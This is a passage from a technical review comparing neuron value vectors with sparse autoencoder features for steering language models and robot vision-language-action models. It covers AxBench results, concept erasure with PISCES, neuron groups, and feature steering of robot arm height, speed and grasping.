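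CTRL-STEER did better on simulated tasks based on BridgeData V2, a dataset of robot demonstrations. The learned controller raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and its success rate from 40 to 48.9 percent. A constant activation of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut the success rate to 14.9 percent. This is the best evidence for adjusting activation strength, although Babu and colleagues don't give the number of rollouts or the variation between them.

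### Can a single action set the speed?

Babu and colleagues justify feedback partly by distinguishing height from speed. They call height a state-based concept because it exists at a single moment, and speed a temporal one because it depends on change over time. They argue that OpenVLA can't compute speed in one forward pass (one run through the network) because it processes each time step separately. If so, a value vector could correlate with speed without being able to control it.

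OpenVLA's output specifies a movement, because three of its seven numbers are changes in the gripper's position. Suppose one action moves the gripper 3 mm forward and 4 mm up, a distance of 5 mm. At ten actions per second, the commanded speed is 50 mm/s. If a neuron led the model to choose the tokens for 6 mm and 8 mm instead, the commanded speed would double for that step. OpenVLA needs several forward passes to choose the movement, one for each token, but it doesn't need any memory of earlier time steps.

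Khayatan and colleagues define speed this way, as the length of the predicted displacement. The argument also fails for the version of π₀-FAST on the UR5, because that model predicts ten successive sets of joint positions at once, and the distances between them determine how fast the arm should move.

Experiments support the objection. Buurmeijer and colleagues found a direction in the internal states of π₀ and π₀-FAST that predicted the commanded vertical displacement. Within a single generation, shifting the state further along this direction at one layer generally changed the displacement more. Babu and colleagues' own BridgeData result also shows that a constant activation can raise a robot's speed without feedback.

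If anything, the arm's height is harder to set with a single action than its speed. OpenVLA's input images show roughly how high the arm is, but each action changes the height only slightly, so reaching a new height takes many steps. When Buurmeijer and colleagues enforced a minimum height by changing the robot's commands directly, they had to start the correction 4 cm early because the arm could rise only a little per step.

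The argument is more convincing for the robot's actual speed, because a collision or a heavy object can make the arm move less than the model commands. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the same change in an action can have different physical effects in different situations, so the best steering direction generally depends on the robot's current state. OpenVLA receives a single image and no measurements from the arm, so it has no direct information about the arm's speed. Holding the actual speed at 30 cm/s, Babu and colleagues' target, would therefore require feedback, but making the robot generally faster or slower would not.

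### Steering strength and task success

Steering can make a robot fail when the new behavior conflicts with the task. Babu and colleagues give the example of an arm that lifts a mug so high that it hits the top of the microwave. When Khayatan and colleagues reduced vertical movement, the gripper stayed too low to lift objects into a basket. In such cases, the steering has the intended effect, and reducing its strength at the right time could help.

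Strong clamping can also damage the model's overall predictions, which seems to explain many of the failures at an activation of 20. In the LIBERO speed test, the robot almost never completed its task. On the LIBERO-Spatial tasks, its average speed fell from 17.5 to 11.9 cm/s, while the measure for fast movements (the speed above a threshold of 20 cm/s) rose from 3.6 to 6.2 cm/s. The arm apparently alternated between sudden bursts and near standstill rather than moving consistently faster.

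Success can also fall suddenly as the activation increases. In the height test, doubling the activation from 5 to 10 had no clear effect on success, but doubling it again cut success by more than half. At activations of 10 and 20, success was lower in the speed test than in the height test. Babu and colleagues describe only one set of neurons, and clamping the same neurons to the same value should have the same effect whether height or speed is being measured. The tests must therefore have differed in more than what they measured, perhaps in which neurons were clamped.

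Khayatan and colleagues found a milder tradeoff between slowing the robot and completing the task with DiMaS, a method that depends on the robot's current internal state. DiMaS collects internal states from slow and fast movements and learns which slow state best corresponds to each fast one. To slow the robot down, it moves the current state part of the way towards the corresponding slow state, unless a classifier classifies the movement as already slow. In π₀.₅, the researchers could move the state about halfway before success began to drop. On long tasks, moving it halfway made the robot significantly slower and reduced success from 96 to 90 percent.

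Clamping has no such safeguard, so it pushes towards the same tokens at every step, even if the robot is already moving slowly or is about to grasp something. Its advantage is that it requires no recorded movements, whereas DiMaS needs examples of both slow and fast ones. But someone still has to run the robot at several clamping strengths to find where its behavior changes and where it starts to fail, because the token lists don't show either.

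## How does the method compare with sparse autoencoders in language models?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually separate concepts more cleanly than single neurons do, but they require training an extra network for each layer. It is unclear whether SAE features also steer a language model better than value vectors, because most tests compare them with prompting or with other learned directions. The two methods also overlap, since researchers often interpret SAE features by projecting them onto the vocabulary, and many features of a closely related kind of network are near copies of single neurons.

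### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has almost the same form as a feed-forward layer. It takes a vector x from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after layer 12, and does two calculations:

zⱼ = σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

The first line is the encoder, which gives each feature j an activation zⱼ. The second is the decoder, which adds up the features' directions dⱼ, weighted by their activations. The constants bⱼ and c are learned, and the function σ sets most activations to zero. The vectors wⱼ and dⱼ correspond to a neuron's key and value vectors. The main difference is that a feed-forward layer learns whatever helps the model predict the next token, while an SAE learns to make its output x̂ match its input x with only a few active features. The language model's own weights don't change while the SAE is trained.

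An SAE normally has many more features than x has entries. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, used 16 times as many, which makes 12,288 features for each layer of the smallest GPT-2, compared with 3,072 neurons. A dictionary that large could copy x without finding anything meaningful, so training also needs a rule that keeps most features inactive. There are several such rules:

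- An L1 penalty adds the sum of the activations, times a constant, to the squared error. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used a constant of 0.001.
- An L0 penalty charges a fixed amount for each active feature. The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features). Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe this version, which Google used for Gemma Scope, its public SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. A feature's activation counts as zero unless it reaches a learned threshold.
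- TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

Suppose x has two entries and the SAE has three features, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). The vector x = (3, 4.2) is exactly 3d₁ + 4.2d₂. Using d₃ alone, with an activation of 5.16, gives about (3.10, 4.13), which has a squared error of 0.014. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.5 for each active feature, it is 1 for the exact version and about 0.51 for the approximation, so training favors the approximation. The approximation is useful if d₃ represents a real concept, but it loses a small part of x.

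To clamp a feature f to a value α, Jørgensen and Hansen first record the error x − x̂. They then replace the feature's activation with α, run the decoder, and add the error back. Everything except the change to feature f cancels, which leaves

x + (α − z_f) d_f

This has the same form as clamping a neuron, which changes the stream by (β − mᵢ)vᵢ. A simpler edit adds αd_f regardless of the feature's current activation. If the error isn't added back, the edited model also loses whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

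### Cost, coverage and error

| | Value vectors | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the directions | The model's own weights | A separately trained network |
| Text needed to find them | None | A billion tokens in Kaneko and colleagues' tests |
| Coverage | What the feed-forward layers write | Any internal vector for which someone has trained an SAE |
| Reconstruction error | None, if all neurons are included | Always some |
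| Repeatability | Identical each time for a given model | Depends on the training text and random seed |

Training an SAE takes far more computation than projecting value vectors. Training one with 16,384 features on a billion tokens for one layer of Gemma-2-2B takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. This doesn't include running Gemma. Projecting the value vectors of all 26 layers takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, over a thousand times fewer. Public SAEs make this training unnecessary, but only for the models and layers they cover.

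SAEs can cover more of the model than value vectors, which show only what feed-forward neurons add to the residual stream. Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers can train SAEs on nearly any internal vector, including the output of attention layers.

An SAE can still miss concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen note that the features aren't guaranteed to be a complete list and that the reconstruction loss probably favors frequent topics. A rare concept may therefore have no feature, even if the model represents it.

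Reconstruction error also affects the model's predictions. Working on one layer at a time, Kaneko and colleagues replaced the model's state after that layer with a reconstruction and measured how much the output distribution changed. Averaged over eight models, the KL divergence was 0.048 for their method, S2S, which trains each layer's features to predict those of the next layer. It was 0.052 for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and generally higher for SAEs trained only to reconstruct the state.

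### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same text can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random weights. Li notes that many features of one SAE then have no close match in the other.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how many features recur when a transcoder is trained again with another seed. Transcoders are like SAEs, except that they take a feed-forward layer's input and learn to predict its output. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 9,800 features, or about 30 percent, had a close match in the second transcoder. With a million features, 22,000 had a match, which is a larger number but only about 2 percent of the total.

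Li tested whether edits carry over between SAEs trained with different seeds, using DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. For each feature, Li found the feature in another SAE with the most similar direction, removed the two separately, and compared how the model's output changed. Li counted an edit as carrying over if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. This happened for 12 to 70 percent of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. It never happened when the second SAE had random directions, so the matches are real. But a researcher who edits a model with one feature may be relying on something specific to one training run. The percentages could differ in language models.

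A value vector's token list doesn't vary in this way, though it can still mislead.

### Many learned features are neurons

The features that recur between seeds are often near copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They treat each gated neuron as two features, one for positive activations and one for negative. Of the 9,800 recurring features in the smallest transcoder, 7,600 were neuron features. Their conclusion that only neuron features recur is too strong, because neuron features made up just under half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder.

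Across 13 public transcoders, neuron features made up about half of the active features in late layers but were much rarer in early layers. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 83 percent in the 27-billion-parameter model. A neuron feature usually has mostly the same highest- and lowest-ranked tokens as the neuron itself, so projecting the neuron's value vector gives nearly the same information without any training.

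Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared neurons and transcoder features directly:

- **Detecting concepts.** Neurons did as well as or better than transcoder features in every one of eight comparisons on a standard set of classification tasks.
- **Detecting phrases.** For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best feature and checked whether it responded most strongly to that phrase. The transcoder feature did so for 75.6 percent of phrases, while neurons almost never did.
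- **Having one meaning.** A neuron's strongest activations were about as consistent as a transcoder feature's. When the test included weaker activations, neurons did noticeably worse.
- **Replacing the layer.** The researchers kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the layer's output. The model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, even though the layer's output was less accurate.

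These results seem to conflict with *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2024. That paper compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet and found that the features were significantly more interpretable and that the best-matching neuron for a feature was usually almost unrelated to it. But that paper looked at SAE features and a different model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski's favorable results for neurons depend on keeping only strong activations. Clamping a neuron to a high value uses it in the range where it is most consistent, so their results are more relevant to steering.

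An SAE may also be poor at finding the units a layer uses. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested this with a model whose feed-forward output is, by design, a sum of a few known value vectors. The average similarity between the true vectors and their closest learned directions was 53 percent higher for a transcoder than for an SAE trained on the layer's output.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that nobody knows how much SAEs improve on neurons for tracing a model's computations, because recent studies have not included neurons as a baseline. Random directions would be another useful baseline. Hoang and colleagues cite work by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs with frozen random weights did about as well as fully trained ones at editing models and detecting concepts.

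### AxBench: SAEs against simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of SAE steering. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, taken from existing labels for Gemma Scope features. The model had to follow ordinary instructions, such as giving advice on staying healthy, while working the concept into its answer. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2, separately, on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

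The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the best one using half of the instructions, and reported results on the other half.

| Method | Training examples of the concept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.894 |
| LoRA (retraining a small set of added weights) | Yes | 0.615 |
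| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | Yes | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | No | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.098 |

Difference in means, a very simple method, averages the model's states on text with the concept, subtracts the average on text without it, and uses the result as a steering direction. It beat SAE features at all four layers, although both were far behind prompting.

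The researchers also tried choosing the SAE feature that best distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it. This raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. The steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157, so a feature that detects a concept well is not necessarily good at producing it.

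Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, which came from the texts that activate each feature and often described single tokens rather than broader ideas. In the earlier tests of output-centric labels, those based on activating texts also gave little information about what amplifying a component does. AxBench therefore tested SAE features together with a questionable way of choosing them, and it didn't test neurons.

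### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tried a better way of choosing features, based on vocabulary projection. They projected each feature's direction and kept its top 20 tokens. They then amplified the feature while the model processed the prompt "In my experience," and checked whether any of those tokens became likely. For the highest-ranked one, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of size V, they calculated

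P = (1 − r/V) × p

The feature's output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. If amplification moves a token from near-zero probability to the top rank with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8.

A feature in layer 22 of Gemma-2 whose token list consists of forms of "hair" scored 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair. Another feature, in layer 8, had a token list of forms of "primary" and scored nearly zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

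Both features had coherent token lists, so the lists alone were not enough to tell which feature would steer well. In the first half of the models, most features had token lists that matched the words that activated them, while features with high output scores were concentrated in the last third. Few features had both a matching token list and a high output score. This is similar to the neurons in OPT that detect "title" and promote words that can follow it.

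Arad and colleagues repeated part of AxBench on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original AxBench result | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, original AxBench result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

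They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but filtering explains only part of it. At layer 31, the score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 before they removed any features, and they suggest this may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering then added only 0.083. At layer 20, it added 0.253, which is more convincing.

Filtering also removes concepts whose features scored poorly from the SAE average, while the other methods' averages include every concept. It doesn't help a user who wants to steer towards one of the omitted concepts. Still, the output score takes only about one run of the model per feature and needs no examples of the concept. It would work equally well for value vectors, but Arad and colleagues tested only SAE features from the residual stream.

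Later work supports testing features before using them. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the features most strongly correlated with a behavior was not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering generally needs to be stronger in deeper layers. In one 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7 percent of the selected features in layer 20 didn't reach the target effect even at the highest strength tested, compared with 46 percent in layer 36. A feature in a later layer may be harder to steer with even if its token list is more accurate.

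### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the SAEs in AxBench were better than their labels. They relabeled features of Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic:

1. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active and predicted that the post had a given tag if the share was above a threshold.
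2. They compared these predictions with the real tags, using a version of the F1 score that corrects for how common each tag is. F1 is high only if a feature is active on most posts with the tag and few others.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

With these labels, SAE features on several of the sites scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. The paper's full title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", and they did outperform weaker ones such as difference in means, but prompting was still better.

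The comparison with LoRA is uneven because LoRA's score came from AxBench's original concepts, while the new SAE scores came from the 50 best matches to tags such as "baseball". Those tags seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers used cross-validation to choose each feature's strength from 20 options. This is reasonable and doesn't add an advantage over the original test, which also tuned strength for each concept, according to Wu and colleagues.

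The ratings of whether the concept was present give better support for the new labels. On those ratings, SAE features with the new labels scored nearly as well as prompting, whereas features with their old labels scored far lower. Easier concepts would help both methods, so they don't fully explain why the gap narrowed. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so accurate labels may matter as much as Arad and colleagues' filter.

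### Erasing concepts with both methods

Researchers can also use SAE features to decide which part of a value vector to change. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, developed a method called PISCES that does this:

1. Project the features of an SAE trained on feed-forward outputs onto the vocabulary, and pick those with many tokens about the target concept at the top or bottom of their lists. Check the selection by hand.
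2. Pass each value vector through the SAE's encoder weights to measure how strongly it contains each chosen feature. Select the vectors that contain at least a set fraction of the maximum for that feature.
3. In the selected vectors, replace the feature's activation with a negative number, run the decoder, and store the result as the new value vector.

The second step is possible because a layer's output is a weighted sum of its value vectors, so both lie in the same space. Suppose a value vector is 2d₁ + d₂, where d₁ represents Harry Potter and d₂ represents chess. Setting the whole vector to zero would remove both. Changing d₁'s activation from 2 to −2 gives −2d₁ + d₂, which reverses the Harry Potter component and leaves the chess component unchanged.

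The researchers erased 11 concepts, including five from Hong and colleagues' ConceptVectors benchmark. They compared PISCES with MEMIT and with two methods that retrain the model, RMU and ELM. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. For the last column, the researchers retrained the edited model on text that was about the concept but didn't contain the answers, to see whether the knowledge returned.

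| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar topics | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
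| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

In Gemma, PISCES had the best combination of results. MEMIT resisted retraining about as well but did much more damage to other knowledge. In Llama, PISCES and RMU performed about equally except on the retraining test, where PISCES did much better. Even so, retraining restored about half to two-thirds of the original accuracy.

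PISCES depends on the SAE having suitable features. It worked well for golf and baseball, whose features had clear token lists, and worse for uranium, which had no such features. Across the 11 concepts, the model tended to lose more general knowledge when PISCES used more features (a correlation of −0.64), probably because small reconstruction errors add up.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that editing whole value vectors would be less precise, because many neurons are polysemantic. That is plausible, but their main results don't include a method that damages whole vectors. Hong and colleagues tested adding noise to a single vector, but they used a different measure, so the results aren't comparable. It is therefore unclear how much of PISCES's success comes from the SAE and how much from changing well-chosen value vectors.

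### Groups of neurons instead of a learned dictionary

Another approach combines neurons that tend to be active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, recorded the activations of a layer's neurons on many tokens and put them in a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per token. They then approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones:

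A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group of neurons by giving each neuron a weight, and the entries of Y measure how strongly each group is present at each token. The method, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, allows negative weights in Z but no negative entries in Y, so it builds up activations by adding groups together. The researchers also set all but the largest weights in each group to zero.

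A group's direction in the residual stream is the weighted sum of its neurons' value vectors, f = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ. Its vocabulary projection is therefore the same weighted sum of their token scores:

E f = Σᵢ zᵢ (E vᵢ)

Combining neurons into a group can reveal concepts that no single neuron's list shows. For example, a group that weights the earlier "tea" and "coffee" neurons equally has "drink" at the top of its list.

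Shafran and colleagues found groups like this in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Groups for the days of the week shared a core set of neurons, with additional neurons for each day. Applying the method again to its own results merged groups for JavaScript and Python into one for programming.

More than three-quarters of the groups responded more strongly to sentences about their labeled concept than to neutral ones. The groups did about as well as large public SAEs trained on feed-forward outputs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

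To test steering, Shafran and colleagues amplified or suppressed each group after the prompt "I think that", at seven strengths defined by how much they changed the model's predictions. A language model rated how well the resulting text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. They report that the groups beat both the public SAEs and difference in means. But the researchers kept only each feature's best result across all strengths and both directions, so the methods could have been compared at different strengths.

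There were only 100 to 400 groups per layer, while a public SAE has thousands of features or more, so the groups probably represent fewer specific concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the approach competitive with SAEs in small tests but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

### The missing comparison

No published test seems to have compared single value vectors with SAE features for steering the same language model with equal side effects. The closest evidence is the earlier output test, in which labels from token lists did better for SAE features than for neurons. This suggests that SAE features have more predictable effects, but the neurons came from Llama and the features from Gemma.

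Kaneko and colleagues used eight methods of learning sparse features to steer eight models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers. To make the comparison fairer, they adjusted each method's strength until it changed the model's output distribution by the same KL divergence, then compared the effects on the task. In the smallest GPT-2, ordinary SAEs changed the probability of positive sentiment by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.167 for S2S, another of the eight methods. S2S came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task, so how the features are trained matters. None of the eight methods used the model's own neurons.

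Adding neurons to such a test would be fairly easy. Researchers could choose value vectors and SAE features for the same concepts by projecting both onto the vocabulary and checking their output scores. They would need to test both single components and small groups, since it may take ten neurons to match the effect of one SAE feature. The averages should include every concept on the original list, with a concept counted as a failure if a method yields no suitable component for it. Otherwise, a method could appear to steer better because it covers fewer concepts.

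## How does the method compare with sparse autoencoders in robot models?

Researchers have used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to change which object a robot arm picks up, how high it lifts the object and whether it grasps anything. Value vectors have produced fewer and less consistent results. But most of these results come from different models and tasks, and the few direct comparisons are too weak to rank the two methods.

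Häon and colleagues chose neurons over sparse autoencoders mainly because training a sparse autoencoder takes robot data, which is scarce. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) object in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* that neurons still mix many concepts, so steering with them may not extend to abstract concepts or combinations of concepts.

### How much robot data does an SAE need?

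Several groups have trained SAEs on robot models with modest resources. Jin and colleagues recorded 50 rollouts per task in the LIBERO simulator and trained each SAE in a few hours on a graphics card. Swann and colleagues used 273,465 time steps from LIBERO and 567,088 from DROID. They averaged all the tokens at each time step into one vector, because storing every token from a single layer would have taken about 3.5 terabytes for DROID. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) kept the tokens separate and used about 52 million of them, about a twentieth of the billion tokens that Kaneko and colleagues used in their language-model tests.

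The shortage of data limits how many features an SAE can learn. Swann and colleagues kept their dictionaries no larger than the internal state because bigger ones contained far more "dead" features, which are never active. Jin and colleagues gave each OpenVLA dictionary 32,768 features, but only 3 to 8 percent of them were ever active in the middle and late layers. That leaves roughly 1,000 to 2,600 usable features per layer, while each layer has 11,008 neurons.

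An SAE may also fail on data unlike its training data. Grant and colleagues trained one on the first layer of X-VLA with LIBERO data, and it explained 99 percent of the variation in the model's states on LIBERO. On data from WidowX, a different robot arm, it explained 34 percent. By the middle of the network, SAEs trained the same way did no better on WidowX than always guessing the average state. Value vectors don't have this problem. So Häon and colleagues' concern was justified, but the data requirement makes SAEs harder to use without ruling them out.

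### Do the features represent concepts or remembered scenes?

Swann and colleagues first checked whether SAE features are interpretable. Of 120 randomly chosen features from π₀.₅ and OpenVLA, 95 consistently matched a recognizable event or visual state. But a feature that responds to one kitchen scene can be interpretable without being much use for steering the model in other scenes.

The researchers therefore divided features into general ones, which respond to the same kind of event in many scenes, and memorized ones, which respond to a particular episode or scene. They labeled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest.

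| Model | Data | Features | Memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ (language-model layers) | LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| π₀.₅ (language-model layers) | DROID | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| OpenVLA | LIBERO-Goal | 9,389 | 99.6% |

The lower figure for DROID suggests that more varied training data produces more general features. The percentages themselves are probably too high. For LIBERO, the classifier calculates the probability that a feature is general as

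σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each feature, o is how many times it switches on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its average peak activation, and r is the fraction of an episode that each activation lasts. One feature marks the arm's starting position and is active in 73 percent of episodes, whatever the task. It switches on only once per episode, so its probability is about 27 percent and it counts as memorized. Even a feature that switched on once in every single episode would count as memorized unless its average peak was close to 1 or higher, while this one's peak is 0.04.

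Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, argue that the high share of memorized features results from how Swann and colleagues built and named them. They trained an SAE on each token separately and started from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature received a name only if it met minimum values for precision and recall, and the name then had to meet the same minimums on episodes they had not used to choose it. For example, if a feature is active on 100 tokens, and the robot is holding the bowl on 95 of those and on 500 tokens overall, the precision is 95 percent and the recall is 19 percent.

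Many features passed this test, but none of the same policy's neurons did. This is the best support so far for the objection that neurons are too mixed. However, the test is about when a neuron is active, while a token list describes what it writes. Clamping overrides a neuron's usual activation, so a neuron that is active in many unrelated situations could still reliably push the arm in one direction. So the result is a stronger argument against using neurons to monitor a robot than against using them to steer it.

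Jin and colleagues found further evidence that features serve more than one task. They selected 30 features linked to events in particular LIBERO tasks, then suppressed each one during its own task and during a different task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 percentage points on the feature's own task and 17.3 on the other. In π₀.₅, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. If each feature stored only one task's movements, suppressing it should have had much less effect on the other task. However, a feature that many tasks share is poorly suited to changing just one of them.

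### Steering with single features

According to Grant and colleagues, *Controlling Vision–Language–Action Policies through Sparse Latent Directions* (Khan, Boskov and colleagues, 2025) avoided the shortage of robot data by training an SAE on text, then used it to steer the gripper of Magma, another VLA model. It found steering directions by comparing pairs of inputs that called for different actions. Swann and colleagues point out that such a direction can combine many features, so the experiment doesn't show that any single feature has a clear effect.

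Swann and colleagues steered π₀.₅ in simulation by adding a single feature's direction to the residual stream. One feature is normally active when the gripper is above an object and about to grasp it. Adding its direction made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Another feature is active while the robot carries an object to its destination. Adding that direction made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. In one run, the arm hit the destination basket and pushed it aside.

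Each feature had the expected effect in all three tasks in which the researchers tried it. These effects are more abstract than "up" or "slow", and would be hard to find in a token list because no single word describes them. But in both cases the robot stopped performing its task. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with clear meanings had little or unpredictable effect when steered. Later work by the same group, according to Grant and colleagues, used features to steer which object a physical robot chose when the instruction was blank.

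Ahmed and colleagues ran the closest SAE counterpart to the "up" and "down" neuron experiments. They clamped single named features in OpenVLA and counted how often the arm moved in the named direction. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, clamping raised this share from 0–25 percent of steps to 92–100 percent. Clamping random features at the same strength had no such effect. The named features' effect is far more consistent than any achieved with value vectors in OpenVLA. However, Ahmed and colleagues used clamping to check what the features do, not to control the robot during a task. An arm that moves down at nearly every step couldn't complete a task such as lifting a bowl onto a plate.

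### Suppressing and amplifying features tied to events

Jin and colleagues chose features by linking them to events in the robot's movement, without relying on words:

1. Simplify the gripper's path to the fewest points that, when joined by straight lines, stay within a set distance of the real path. These points usually mark moments such as a grasp or a release.
2. Group similar points from different rollouts of the same task, using the camera images, the arm's state and how far the task has progressed.
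3. Rank each SAE feature by how sharply its activation spikes, rises or falls at these events.
4. Set one top-ranked feature to zero during new rollouts and measure task success.

The table compares the results with those for the features most active overall and for random features. Each number is the average success rate after the researchers suppressed one feature at a time.

| Location | No change | Event-linked | Most active | Random |
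|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅ language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π₀.₅ action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the link to events clearly helped find features the robot needs. In π₀.₅'s action expert, suppressing any of the top features from either ranking stopped the robot from completing its tasks. Such features are important but used too broadly for precise steering.

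A control experiment also raises doubts about how much the SAE contributed. The researchers reduced a feature's activation to 60 percent of its normal value and compared this with changes of the same size along other directions. In π₀.₅'s action expert, changing the SAE feature reduced success from 99 to 77 percent. Changing a direction from principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that finds the directions of greatest variation, reduced it to 79.5 percent, and changing a single coordinate of the internal state reduced it to 83 percent. In OpenVLA, none of the changes had a clear effect.

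Jin and colleagues then amplified features in the action expert to 1.5 times their normal activation. Two features raised the maximum height of a bowl by 6.1 and 7.2 cm, and the robot completed its task every time. This is notable because steering with value vectors had mostly worked only to keep the arm low. However, the researchers had screened six features for each of the two tasks, and one of the two successful features came from a random sample, so it is unclear whether the event-based ranking helps to find such features.

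In a follow-up, amplifying another feature raised the bowl by only 0.9 cm. When the robot received an unrelated instruction, amplifying this feature didn't increase the lift. Amplification adjusted a movement the robot was already making but couldn't start one.

### Features with more than one dimension

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction and one activation, which suits a concept that is either present or absent. Many quantities in robotics, such as how far the gripper is open, vary continuously. An SAE tends to split these into several features that each cover part of the range.

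*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* replaces each feature with a block of directions that activate together. A block with three directions adds z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ to the state. The length of (z₁, z₂, z₃) shows how strongly the concept is present, and its position shows which version of the concept is present. One block represents both how far the gripper is open and which side of it a given part of the image shows. An ordinary SAE used a separate feature for each side.

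To test steering, the researchers told a robot to put one object in a basket and edited the features at the token for that object's name to make it pick up another. They moved the objects and basket before every trial. With blocks, the robot put the other object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials, compared with 45 of 60 with an ordinary SAE, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.01).

The comparison gives the blocks a slight advantage. The researchers edited an average of 2.3 blocks or 2.5 ordinary features, but 2.3 blocks contain about seven directions. Editing the token for the object's name is also close to rewriting the instruction, so it should work better than editing a neuron elsewhere in the model.

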